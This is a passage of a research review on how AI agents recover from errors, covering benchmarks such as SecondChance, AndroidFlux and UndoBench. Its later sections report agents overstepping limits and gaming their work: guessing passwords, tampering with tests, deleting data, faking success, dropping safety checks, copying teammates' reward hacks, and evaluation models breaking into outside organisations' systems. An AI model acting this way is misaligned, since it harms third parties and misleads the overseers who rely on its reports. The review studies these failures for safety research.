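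To read *k* as something that happens during a run, Zhao has to assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task, and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties. This is the hardest assumption to defend, and METR's data can't be used to test it because they never include one task at two lengths. A four-hour research problem may need a cleverer idea than a one-hour problem, and an agent without that idea would fail however well it handled its errors. In that case, a shape of 3.3 would mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than human time, and it wouldn't be evidence that errors build up.

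Zhao thinks the data fit both readings. The claim that the risk of failure falls as a run goes on has lost its main support, but the repeated runs do not establish that errors compound.

### The same task at several lengths

Running the same task at several lengths, many times each, would decide between them. Zhao suggests nested versions, in which each shorter task is the beginning of the next. For example, three versions of a website task could end when the agent has set up a branch in the right repository, when it has written the first page, and when it has committed the whole site. Each version should have its own runs, with the agent told where to finish, because cutting long runs short would count errors that the agent was about to repair.

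If an agent completes the 10-step version of a task 90% of the time and the hazard is constant, it should complete the 40-step version 66% of the time. That figure would be 73% if the hazard falls with a shape parameter of 0.8, and 19% if it rises with a shape parameter of 2. Since the task is the same throughout, differences between tasks can't produce the result.

Wang, Bai and colleagues built something close to this. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as one or two extra permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filtering operations in a database query. The shorter and longer versions differ in far fewer ways than the short and long tasks in METR's data, but an inserted step may be harder than the surrounding steps and may also make those steps harder.

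Mittal's hidden chain avoids most of that problem because every hop requires the same operation. Between eight and sixteen hops, Qwen2.5-72B's drop in success corresponds to a shape of about 3.9, and DeepSeek-V3's to about 1.7. These values are very rough because there were so few runs at each length, but they show that shapes as high as Zhao's can occur when only the length changes. But the hazard does not rise in every repetitive task, since Serval's model kept its counter without an error for 8,000 steps.

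The risk may also rise and fall within a single run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the hazard directly in a simulated test of patience, in which a model chose each minute whether to keep waiting or eat. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and again between minutes 14 and 19, a pattern that no Weibull curve can describe. Waiting is quite unlike building software, but if the hazard's shape varies this much between models on one simple task, a single answer for all agents is unlikely.

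Even if the hazard clearly rose, the cause would be uncertain, since later steps might be harder even for an agent that had made no errors. Zhao therefore proposes planting errors in some runs. If the hazard jumps after a planted error and stays high, the error is making later failure more likely. If it jumps and then returns to the level of the untouched runs, the agent has recovered. If it climbs just as much in runs without errors, the length or difficulty of the task is enough to explain the rise.

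## What agents do when they are handed the same error

An agent's recovery rate in recorded runs depends on both how well it fixes errors and which errors it makes. Suppose agent A makes 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and fixes 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Agent B makes 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones, and fixes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A recovers from 73% of its errors and B from only 42%, although B is better at fixing both kinds. If both faced the same 50 easy and 50 hard errors, A would fix 45% and B 60%.

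To compare how agents handle the same error, researchers save a checkpoint of the environment and the agent's history right after it occurs, then let different agents continue from identical copies. Because all of them face the same damage, differences in outcome come from the agents, their harnesses or chance.

An agent's chance of recovering can depend heavily on which error it inherits. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) had one model take over failed runs by three other desktop agents, starting immediately after the error. Given three attempts at each run, it completed 16.6% of those from Kimi-K3, 12.7% of those from EvoCUA-32B and 4.7% of those from Qwen3.5-35B. Since the same model took over every run, the gap came mostly from the errors and tasks it inherited.

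### 129 errors and four levels of help

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) compared 12 models on the same errors. The errors came from ten open-weight models attempting tasks in three simulated environments. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a telecom or bank customer played by a language model. In BFCL, it carries out a scripted series of requests, and in AppWorld it manages a person's apps. Dokme and colleagues selected 129 errors that had changed the environment from 4,568 runs, both successful and failed. For example, one agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool returned a success message that gave no sign of the mistake.

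The 12 models then continued from the checkpoints, except that the two OpenAI models did not run AppWorld. Each model tried each checkpoint once at each of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations. The levels were no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, and a repair plan. The plan described the error, gave a tested way to undo it if there was one, and explained when to involve the user.

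Correction means only that the agent undid the specific damage. To recover completely, it also had to finish the task and leave protected state intact. In τ²-bench, it also had to meet the customer's goal, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
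|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best, and its lead isn't due to skipping AppWorld. In the two environments where it ran, the next-best model, Gemma-4-31B, completed 14% of recoveries with a plan, about half GPT-6.1-sol's rate.

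Knowing about the error made little difference to most models. In τ²-bench, only GPT-6.1-sol improved steadily, with complete recoveries rising from 21% unaided to 24% when it was told there was an error, 29% when it was told where the error was, and 34% when it was given a plan. The other 11 models corrected nothing without a plan, even when the prompt named the exact wrong action. Agents in annotated runs often ignored evidence of their mistakes, but these results suggest that pointing it out would not be enough, because most of the models also needed someone to work out the repair.

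These low rates partly reflect the reasoning settings. Dokme and colleagues turned thinking off in the Qwen3 models and ran GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort, so the same models might recover more often with more reasoning.

### Correcting an error without recovering

With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but made no complete recoveries, because it never met the customer's goal. Across all models, only 17 of 54 corrections in τ²-bench led to a complete recovery, compared with 37 of 72 in BFCL and 18 of 25 in AppWorld.

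An agent can also complete the task without repairing the damage from the error. This happened in 40 of the 84 successful continuations in AppWorld, and some of them left a duplicate payment in place. In a follow-up with 18 τ²-bench errors that were known to be fixable, GPT-5.5 passed the task in 36 of 54 unaided runs but corrected the error in none of those 36. Judged by task success alone, they would look like recoveries. When given a plan, GPT-5.5 corrected the error in 29 runs.

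Most models also rarely mentioned the error. On the same 18 errors in the main study, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of its runs but corrected none of the errors. In 26% of its runs it made another change to the same account or phone line, though Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether those changes were wrong.

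Whether a repair is acceptable depends on what the user expects. In the follow-up, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries when it knew where the error was. Only 2 of those count under a stricter rule that requires the model to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before fixing it. When the model was given a plan that told it to ask first, it completed 44 recoveries, and 43 of them count under the stricter rule. The model was able to ask for consent but usually didn't unless told to.

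Of the 84 BFCL runs that corrected the error with a plan, 13 later undid the correction. Dokme and colleagues also ran a control on 18 BFCL errors, in which the harness repaired the error before ten open-weight models continued. The model undid the repair at least once in 20 of the 180 runs.

That control directly estimates how much the rest of a run depends on an error. Repairing the error raised task success by 44 percentage points over unaided continuation (95% interval 30 to 60). The gap is partly automatic, because BFCL compares the environment with a reference after each turn, and a run with unrepaired damage will usually fail that check. Even so, the models could often do the remaining work once someone else had fixed the error.

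### Errors that no agent could fix

A low recovery rate means little if the errors cannot be fixed, so before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a repair for each of the 129 errors. They fixed 57 by carrying out a repair on the restored checkpoint. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could undo the damage. For the other 57, they found neither a repair nor a proof, so it is unknown whether those errors can be fixed.

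No model corrected any of the 15 impossible errors, and models corrected only four of the unknown ones. On the fixable errors it faced, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan and about 32% without one, both twice its overall rates. These errors are probably easier than average, since most involve a single field or effect. Still, 12 of the 57 fixable errors were not corrected by any model, even with a plan. Deleted AppWorld records were especially difficult to restore, and models with a plan did so in only 2 of 60 runs.

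"Impossible" here means that no action can restore the original state. In one BFCL run, a user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't remove it from the order book, so the error counts as impossible to undo, even though a real customer might well accept a prompt cancellation and an apology.

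Dokme and colleagues also examined when repair stopped being possible in 30 BFCL runs. To identify the exact action that ruled it out, they had to find a working repair just before the action and prove that none existed just after it. They could do this in nine runs, and in each one the erroneous action itself made repair impossible. In 14 runs the error was still fixable at the end, and in seven they could not tell.

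This differs from the one-step recovery window in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, which ended at lock-in whether or not a repair was still possible. Only a check before the action could have helped when the repair window closed immediately, but when it never closed, the agent could fix the mistake at any later point in the run. The pattern may be less clear outside a simulation, where a customer can read a mistaken email or a bank can settle a payment while the agent works on something else.

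### The cost of one wrong action on a phone

To isolate the effect of a single error, researchers can also restore the state just before it. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, did this with agents that operate Android phones. Their larger set has 312 checkpoints, with errors labelled by a language model, and they tested 16 agents on it. Each agent started some runs from scratch and took over others just before or just after another agent's first error. These are some of the success rates:

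| Agent | From scratch | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in FinalRun | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Average of all 16 agents | 53.7% | 48.3% | 42.1% |

On average, taking over an unfinished run lowered scores by about five points, and the error itself lowered them by another six. The error's effect is modest, but Lim and colleagues count any step that fails to advance the task as an error and include only recoverable errors. An agent restored to just before the error may also make the same mistake, which narrows the gap.

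Early errors reduced success more than later ones. Going back to just before the error raised success by 8.8 points if the original agent had taken no more than three steps by then, but by only 3.4 points if it had taken at least seven. For these later errors, it helped more to leave the mistake in place and give the agent a good next action, which raised success by 5.9 points compared with a bad one. After early errors, the choice of next action made almost no difference. This fits the idea that early mistakes affect more of what follows, though early and late errors may also come from different kinds of task.

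The harness also mattered. MobileRun and FinalRun are frameworks that add planning and checking to the same model. FinalRun did well from scratch but lost 25 points when it took over another agent's run, while MobileRun lost only 10. On a smaller set of 80 human-verified checkpoints, MobileRun raised success after the error from 27.5% to 67.5%. It also raised success from scratch by about as much, from 40% to 78.8%, so the gain was not only in recovery. Gemini Flash 3.0 also did better after the error with reasoning turned off (41.3%), which makes the framework's advantage look smaller.

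### Errors left for longer on a desktop

Damage can grow if an agent continues after an error. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, tested this with GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases based on the mistakes of 12 desktop agents. The agent under test took over zero, one, three or five steps after the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus succeeded in 55.1% of cases when it took over right after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps later, while GPT 5.1 fell from 23.4% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps move the computer further from the task's goal and leave a misleading history. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

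Recognising the error explains only part of the difference between agents. GPT 5.1 recognised it in 33.9% of cases. Pairing it with Jedi-7B, a smaller model that helps it locate items on the screen, barely changed that rate (34.6%) but raised its success rate right after the error from 23.4% to 55.8%. The pair was either better at carrying out a repair or simply better at using the computer.

Hu and colleagues extended the delay to 25 steps. They built long workflows that span several applications and restored 2,250 states from 619 failed runs. In their main test, each of six agents resumed its own failures, so the results do not compare agents on the same errors. No agent noticed the error in more than 44.0% of runs at any delay, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts. Averaged across agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised the error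 and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

GPT 5.5's success rate was 20.1% right after the error, 25.5% after 20 steps and 18.9% after 25, so it did not fall steadily with delay. This is compatible with the decline Bu and colleagues found, because the number of available states shrank from 602 to 231 as the delay grew, and the later states come only from runs that lasted long enough to reach them.

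Hu and colleagues link the drop after 20 steps to the limit of 20 screenshots in the agent's context. After that point, the context no longer includes the screen where the error happened. But the data are thin. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 7.7% to zero over those five steps, and 7.7% could be a single success in 13 states.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can return a computer to an earlier state. They replayed a successful run up to a chosen step, introduced actions that took it off course, and then gave the agent a few steps to recover. To check the result, they replayed the rest of the successful run. The agent passed if those actions still completed the task and the screen matched the earlier one.

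Without instructions to restore the earlier state, EvoCUA-32B passed less than 1% of the time. Telling agents to restore it and showing them what it looked like raised the pass rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to restore the earlier state. This is consistent with the small effect of a notice in the tool-use experiments, because a picture of the desired state provides far more information than a statement that something went wrong.

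An agent can fail this test and still recover from its mistake. If it types a wrong value, for example, it can usually replace it without going back to the exact state before the mistake. With a recovery procedure added, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on complete tasks went from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B's went from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each setting had only two runs, so both changes could be due to chance.

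### Faults with and without an error message

Agents also face faults they did not cause. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into 24 multi-step BFCL tasks and tested six models in 1,920 trials. Each agent reached the fault through its own actions, not through a history inherited from another model. In three conditions, the tool call returned an explicit error because of a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In a fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

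Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors but only 58.8% of trials with wrong values. The lower figure overstates how many wrong values they caught, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly. If they would have raised false alarms at the same rate in the wrong-value trials, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Asking the agent to check every result made no clear difference.

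Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% rate after a timeout was close to the baseline. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

The corresponding figure for wrong values was 60.4%, but they could still do harm. The fault changed only what the agent read, so an agent could leave the environment in the right state and still give the user a false answer.

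Models that detected faults more often were not always more likely to respond to them. Models with reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate. Reasoning also had no consistent benefit in the phone experiments. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate after an error by 17.5 points and lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's by 13.8.

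### The same fault at different moments

An agent that loses its connection may not know whether its last action went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested agents in this situation by pairing each run that had a fault with one that did not. In the main experiment, two small Llama models worked through 12 business workflows. They succeeded in 83.5% of runs without a fault, but in only 46.7% of the same cases when an action went through and the confirmation never arrived.

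With a harness that simply retried failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded 78.4% of the time when the connection failed before the action took effect, but only 21.5% of the time when it failed afterwards. Retrying is safe in the first case but can repeat a payment in the second. In four workflows where the fault could leave an action half finished, simple retries never worked.

These failures are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the harness did the retrying. When the agent tagged its requests but only some services checked the tags, the success rate after a lost confirmation was 33.2%. It rose to 97.2% when Sah and colleagues made the receiving services discard duplicate requests. The same mishap can therefore ruin most runs or almost none, depending on the software around the agent. The averages also depend heavily on the choice of workflows. With the Llama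 models, simple retries caused duplicates every time in five of the 12 workflows and never in some others.

### Whose errors the agents inherit

Giving every agent the same history makes the comparison fair, but it tests agents on inherited errors rather than their own. An agent that misreads a screen may misread it again when it checks its work, while another agent may see the mistake immediately. Agents could therefore do better on inherited errors than on their own. An unfamiliar history can also hurt performance, as it did for FinalRun. In contrast, Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use succeeded in 40.4% of phone tasks from scratch and 57.7% when it took over just before another agent's error.

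Inserting faults lets researchers control the kind and timing of a mishap, but the faults may not resemble the mistakes agents make. The planted errors in the self-conditioning experiments have the same limitation. Dokme and colleagues avoid this problem by using errors from real attempts, but those attempts came from ten open-weight models, and the mistakes of stronger agents may be harder to spot.

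The main SecondChance results also come from one run for each combination of model, checkpoint and level of help. In the follow-up with three runs, GPT-6.1-sol still improved with each level of help, so that pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The many runs cover a narrow range of errors. The 18 fixable τ²-bench errors come from only 14 telecom tasks, and in 17 of the 18 the agent acted on the wrong item, such as the wrong phone line.

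None of these experiments measures how often errors occur. Hu et al. and Bu et al. used only failed runs, which leaves out errors that the original agent fixed. Dokme et al. included successful runs but chose errors to balance the different kinds, not to match how often agents make them. This selection helps explain why their models rarely recovered unaided, while agents in annotated runs recovered from roughly 30% of their mistakes.

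Predicting how an agent will do in practice therefore requires knowing how often it makes each kind of error and how often it recovers from that kind. Agent B in the opening example repairs every kind of error at a higher rate than Agent A, but if both make 100 errors in the same amount of work, B leaves 58 unrepaired and A leaves 27.

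## Whether unsafe conduct after a mishap comes from the agent or its circumstances

An agent that can't repair a mishap can stop and ask for help, but some agents try to get around their permissions, delete data to free up space, or report a success they did not achieve. People commonly attribute this conduct either to the agent or to its circumstances.

One explanation is that the mishap reveals a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Developers train agents partly by rewarding finished tasks, and an agent trained this way may learn to treat every obstacle as something to get past, including those people put there on purpose. While the permitted route works, nobody can see this tendency, because finishing the task and respecting the limits call for the same actions. When a mishap blocks that route, the agent has to choose between the two.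 On this view, bad luck doesn't excuse the agent's conduct, because any agent that works for long enough will have some bad luck.

The other explanation is that almost any agent would do the same in that state. The agent has an impossible task, no approved way to give up and a context full of failed attempts, and its instructions may contain false statements about its surroundings. If this explanation is right, the fault lies with whoever built the setup, and replacing the model would achieve little because the next one would behave the same way.

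Unsafe conduct after a mishap can come partly from the agent and partly from its circumstances, because a disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The disagreement is over whether other agents would have behaved better in the same state, and whether this agent would have behaved better in a slightly different one.

### Blocked tasks and a way to hand over

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 102 bug-fixing tasks, breaking the environment in 12 different ways. Six of these faults made the task impossible without outside help, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. The others cleared after a retry, blocked only the testing, or left no bug to fix. Eight models made 19,371 runs in total, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

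For most faults, the researchers wrote down what an agent would have to see to know that it was stuck. If it couldn't edit files, for example, it had to have an edit refused and also either see that the administrator owned the files or try to change the permissions and fail. A program then marked the step at which each run met this standard.

When a fault meant that only outside help could restore progress, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of runs used up the whole budget. Continuing to act after gathering such evidence is called over-persistence.

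In 3.8% of these runs, the agent also made a request that Chen and colleagues class as unsafe, such as an attempt to guess a password, read protected credentials or tamper with tests. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 13 to conclude that it could not edit the source code. At step 69 it tried to guess a password, and at step 74 it changed a test file so that the tests would run on substitute code. It reached the limit at step 80 without fixing anything.

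Every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck, so ignorance of the barrier can't explain the requests. The timing is weaker evidence about motive, because an agent has no reason to look for a way around a barrier before running into it.

The researchers then repeated each run with one addition, a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions to use it for faults the agent could not fix. Agents in the original runs were not trapped, since they could already end a run and mark their work as unverified. Even so, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. Among the pairs of runs where the agent had enough evidence both times, the share with an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The remaining 29 unsafe runs came from two models:

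| Model | Used up the budget, no tool | Unsafe request, no tool | Unsafe request, with tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

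Someone who blames the circumstances can point out that the same models made no unsafe requests in 816 runs without a fault, or in 1,632 runs with a fault that cleared. Four of the six models that made such requests stopped when they had a form for handing over the work, so it would be strange to call those four reckless.

One argument for blaming the agent is that all eight models faced the same faults on the same tasks, yet their shares of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 18%. Over-persistence doesn't explain this range. Haiku used up its budget almost twice as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash but made unsafe requests about one-thirtieth as often. GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped before the limit and still made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs. Something about the models must determine what they do with the extra steps.

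The tool also reduces unsafe conduct partly by shortening runs, which gives agents fewer chances to do anything unsafe. With the tool, agents made 55% fewer calls after they had enough evidence. If every call carried the same risk, that alone would have cut the share of unsafe runs from 3.89% to about 1.8%. The actual share was 0.68%, which suggests that agents also made different choices, unless most of the risk comes late in long runs. The count includes requests that the environment refused, so it measures attempts rather than harm.

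The tool had a small downside. In ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent handed over without fixing anything, and in nine of those the agent was GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Damage and faked success in ordinary runs

Agents also do harm in runs where nobody has planted a fault. Rahman and colleagues audited their annotated runs for safety, including those the benchmarks scored as solved, and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Most destroyed files, data or databases. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. One agent deleted the installed packages in its environment, and another killed the process recording its session and still got credit for solving the task.

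Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of space or context. The shortage explains why the agent tried to free something, but not why it chose an unsafe way to do it, since a safer option existed every time. Still, the audit can't show whether other agents would have chosen better, because that would require knowing how many runs faced the same shortage without causing damage.

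The count is also rough, because two language models made the final judgements and they disagreed on these actions more than on anything else in the study. If each action came from a different run, 2.6% of the 2,518 runs contained one.

Faked success is more common. Zhao and colleagues found that agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs (roughly 308 of 1,184). In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, typically at exactly that step. The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to a failure the agent can no longer repair, rather than a cause of failure.

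The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. In a typical failed run, more than half of the steps come after lock-in anyway. Fabrication could also cause lock-in, because an agent that starts to invent results has usually stopped looking for real ones. An annotator looking for the last chance of recovery might well mark that step.

About three-quarters of failed runs contained no fabrication, so being stuck doesn't force an agent to lie. But some tasks give agents more opportunity to lie than others. Rahman and colleagues found that agents most often faked success on open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check would expose them. If an agent fakes nothing on a task with strict tests, that may be only because the tests would have caught it.

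### Safety checks lost on a detour

An agent can also act unsafely by finding another way to do what the user asked. Suppose it has to scan a report for private information before uploading it, and the scanner is down. It could find another scanner or stop. It could also upload the report unscanned, which would complete the request but skip the privacy check.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 workflows that each required a protective step, such as a backup before an edit, a scan before an upload or an access check before a database query. In some of the 756 runs, they made the protective service fail temporarily. They then checked the actual files, uploads and queries to see whether the agent had acted without protection.

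With these targeted faults, agents acted without the required protection in 49.4% of runs. But they also did so in 33.5% of runs with no fault. Agents dropped the protection after running into a fault in 16.5% of the targeted runs, compared with 3.6% of runs where the researchers placed faults at random, partly because agents ran into random faults less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped the protection after a fault, it still completed the task, so a score based on task success would have missed those runs.

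The models differed even more than in the blocked coding tasks. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. For Qwen Plus, targeted faults raised the rate of unprotected action by 58 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it skipped the protection from the outset in 25 of 36 targeted runs. It would have been rated one of the safest models in a test that measured only behaviour after mishaps.

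For some models, the number of failures also affected how often they acted unsafely. In a follow-up, Ma and colleagues made the service fail once, twice or three times. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7, 16 and 20 of 36 runs, respectively, while Qwen Plus stayed between 10 and 13. More information did not reliably prevent unsafe conduct. In 68 runs, agents went ahead after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

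### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work together, one agent's misconduct becomes part of another's circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. Agents could pass it only by writing code that produced that answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

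Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule were the same in both cases. Before anyone had submitted anything, a third of the team agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

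This is some of the best evidence that circumstances matter, because small changes in the text moved the same model from mostly honest to almost always dishonest. The change also depended on what stayed in the context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared once the conversation was gone.

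Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So the situation did not force every agent to cheat, and models seem to differ in how they respond to it. But that difference may not carry over to other tests. Vaid notes that in separate work on coding teams, Hu et al. found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Some agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even when a reviewer had rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A teammate's submission shows other agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is acceptable, and a rejection removes only the suggestion. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to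 2.

### Four tests that reached the internet

Real incidents show how hard it can be to divide the blame between an agent and its circumstances. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an alignment assessment, which analysed how far the models' own behaviour was at fault.

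In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which systems were in scope. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

Two of the incidents began with a clear mishap. An internal research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the public internet, decided after many tests that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an uninvolved third party's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It realised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in the test harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in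 the meantime it broke into a stranger's machine and read personal information.

In the other two cases, the model was struggling with its task. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its target, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead, in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository for its target to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.

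The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, and it still believes none of the four would have happened in properly isolated environments.

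One of its experiments strongly supports this view. The researchers restarted the internal research model from points in its own run, with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it found its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where its reasoning had already turned to whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. On this evidence, much of the harm came from the lack of an option to stop, and such an option works best soon after the mishap.

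Anthropic nevertheless concluded in September that the conduct was misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. The case is strongest for Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described 1% of them as real. It could read the evidence correctly but didn't do so while pursuing the task.

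If the model had acted unsafely because it falsely believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the unsafe conduct. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from using that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route to the same goal in 22% of reruns.

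Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Further signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. The two models did similar things for different reasons, so a fix for one might not work for the other.

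A reminder to stay within scope also became less effective as the model kept working. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. The effect resembles the self-conditioning seen in the running-sum task. It is fair to describe it either as a flaw in the model or as a result of the position the run had reached.

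The misconfiguration can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the same model access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

### Different models in the same position

Anthropic also put other models into the recorded runs just before a harmful step and sampled their next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never went ahead, while Mythos 5 did so about 77% of the time. But at the point where the internal research model turned to its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. So a model that seems safe at one point can be among the worst at another. Each sample covers only one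 turn, and most of the models were continuing a history that another model had written.

Simulated versions of the exercise avoid the borrowed history. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The models therefore differed widely in similar circumstances, but none of the eight tested was always safe. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they had written that at least part of their situation was fake, which was true in these tests.

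Training may explain part of the gap. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released a version trained without those tasks and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a partway checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the difference came from the models. But the company did not find a single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on.

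An agent can also seem to show good judgement when it was only lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions offers an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the stretches are not independent, it might never stop.

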